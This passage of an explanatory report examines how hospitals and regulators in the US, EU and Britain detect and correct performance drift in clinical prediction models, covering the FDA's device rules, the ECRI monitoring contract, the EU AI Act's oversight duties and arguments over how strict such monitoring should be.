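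Levy and colleagues also used decision curves, which compare net benefit at different risk thresholds. Over a wide range of thresholds, the original models would have led to worse decisions than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one. The updated models generally improved decisions, and calibration differed little by sex, race or virus variant.

The software waits 28 days for outcomes and then checks the latest 2,000 patients, although the paper's abstract describes its detection of drift as immediate. The 12 hospitals together admitted about 36 COVID-19 patients a day, so it took an average of 55 days to accumulate 2,000 patients. One hospital of average size would have needed about 22 months.

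Automatic correction can also miss a small group of patients. In the earlier example, 5% of patients were new and died three times as often as predicted, but overall mortality was only one point above the prediction. The software updates the model only if the average gap exceeds three points, so it would probably do nothing. An update would raise the predicted risk for all patients, including those whose predictions were already right.

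Updates can also wrongly correct a model for the effects of successful treatment. In the earlier example of alerts that halved deaths, software could automatically recalibrate the model to the lower death rate and stop the alerts without anyone asking why deaths had fallen. Levy and colleagues recommend that a clinician, a developer or preferably both review the updates periodically. A check before each release, like the one in AEGIS, would be safer if it compared patient groups as well as averages.

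### Which American models count as devices

In the United States, whether a regulator monitors a clinical prediction model depends largely on whether the law counts it as a medical device, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains that software can fall outside the definition if it meets all four of these conditions: it does not analyze medical images or signals, it uses ordinary medical information, it supports a clinician's judgment without directing it, and it lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation.

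The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation. In its examples, whether it would enforce them depends on how soon the predicted event might happen.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to oversee as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
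| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

By analogy, the veterans' 90-day risk score and the Penn cancer model probably fall outside device rules, while a sepsis alert that requires a quick response does not. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the FDA's examples of devices. The position is uncertain between 24 hours and 90 days, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the FDA has not specified which time frame would require review. According to National Law Review, the agency removed most, but not all, of the wording that automatically treated time-critical software as a device under one criterion. Another criterion still excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because the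 clinician would have no time to review the recommendation.

Under this boundary, models like Penn's are the least likely to face device monitoring, even though their predictions take months to check and a decline can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

Bayesian Health (2026) announced on May 12 that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, which it called the first cleared tool to monitor patients continuously for the condition. The company said such tools had historically been outside FDA oversight. It has a commercial interest in drawing that contrast, but hundreds of hospitals did use Epic's sepsis model for years.

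The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The company's main evidence is a study of 764,707 encounters at five hospitals, 17,538 of them with sepsis. In that study, the software caught 82% of cases, and doctors confirmed one in three alerts. The company also claims that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on alerts in time. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is easier to recognize, which could explain part of that difference. The clearance announcement includes no plan for monitoring results by patient group or for withdrawing the device if its performance declines.

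### Device changes and the ECRI contract

Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA that describes the changes they plan to make after clearance, how they will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, changes within it need no new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that other changes can still require one. The final guidance, which National Law Review dates to August 18, 2025, is not binding, and a manufacturer that never intends to update its model doesn't need a plan.

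The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported the draft in January 2025. In early 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's B-list of planned guidance.

The agency's adverse event database does not fill the gap. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 events involving 823 AI devices, which found that neither covariate shift nor concept shift counts as an adverse event. A gradual decline therefore produces nothing to report. A hospital might report one missed case of sepsis, but someone has to count many cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%.

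A new federal contract could provide those counts for some devices. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment, announced on December 3 that the FDA had hired it to build a monitoring system. ECRI will analyze 12 months of data from participating hospitals, post the results on public dashboards and test selected devices. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only after that, the full results can't arrive before spring 2028.

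The project would let hospitals that are too small to measure a model's decline on their own learn from others. But it covers AI-enabled devices, so prediction tools outside the device rules may not be monitored this way. ECRI has not said whether the dashboards will show results separately for different patient groups. If they don't, data from more hospitals could hide a model's failure in one group just as a single hospital's overall average can.

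### European duties and the postponed date

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices on the market. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many clinical AI systems, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*. Article 72 of the Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life.

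Article 26 requires hospitals, as deployers, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it.

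These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review).

Even then, hospitals will have to work out what to measure. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither American nor European rules specify which results should trigger an update or a rollback, or what level of performance is acceptable. The AI Act allows changes that the provider planned in advance, but the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

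The table compares these rules with PACS-AI's own policy.

| Rule | Results by patient group | Time limit for finding a decline | Person with power to stop the model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance | Recommends describing groups with untested or variable results | None | None | Clinician's own judgment |
| FDA change plans | Depends on the manufacturer's plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
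| ECRI contract | Not announced | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Provider's instructions, where appropriate | None | Overseers with authority and a way to stop the system | Suspend use, with no replacement specified |
| PACS-AI policy | Yes | None given | None given | Silent mode, then rollback |

In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools* is written for hospital departments and calls for continuous monitoring. It is a draft from a professional body, so it lacks the force of an accreditation rule.

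### Arguments for lighter and stricter duties

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental change. Coleman (2025) makes a more detailed case for restraint in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*. He would limit extra monitoring to AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and rely on ordinary device safety procedures for the rest.

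If a rule covers only unpredictable models, its scope depends on what counts as unpredictable. Epic's original sepsis model always gives the same score for the same data, but its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. A rule that exempted fixed formulas because their outputs are predictable would exempt many of the models whose performance fell short.

Cost is a stronger argument for lighter duties, especially at small hospitals. PACS-AI needs its own network connections at each site and expensive graphics processors. Afdideh and colleagues did not measure how much computing, storage or staff time AEGIS would need. A small hospital could pay for monitoring and still learn little. The invented hospital needed 20 weeks to check mortality in its new group, and with a fifth as many such patients it would have needed almost two years. If the law required a small hospital to report results for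 every group, most reports would contain only noise, and the hospital might give up a useful model to avoid the work.

Strict control of model changes can also prolong harm. If Levy and colleagues' New York models had needed a new authorization for each correction, clinicians could have spent months using predicted risks of death that were twice as high as they should have been. This is a good reason to make small, planned corrections easy, but not to weaken monitoring, because a hospital has to detect an error before it can correct it.

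Supporters of stricter duties want monitoring to include the patients most likely to be missed. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends checking calibration and patient groups, and having a defined way to roll back a model or continue without AI. The published evidence of decline in the veterans' score and the Penn model came from researchers who chose to look for it, which supports the case for stricter duties.

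*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI errors and near misses as they already review unexpected deaths, without assigning blame. Each review would end with a corrective action, an accountable owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. But someone must first notice a case that looks wrong, and a slow decline in a model's performance, spread over hundreds of patients, might never produce such a case.

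Some of these duties cost much more than others. Large manufacturers and pooled projects such as ECRI's can measure performance by patient group more easily than a small hospital can, because they can combine data from many sites. They would still need local outcome data, and a group found at only one hospital would remain hard to assess. Any hospital can afford to choose a person who can switch the model off and to agree on what staff will do without it, and neither task requires statistics. When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, it relied on nurses' complaints rather than a measurement of the model's accuracy.
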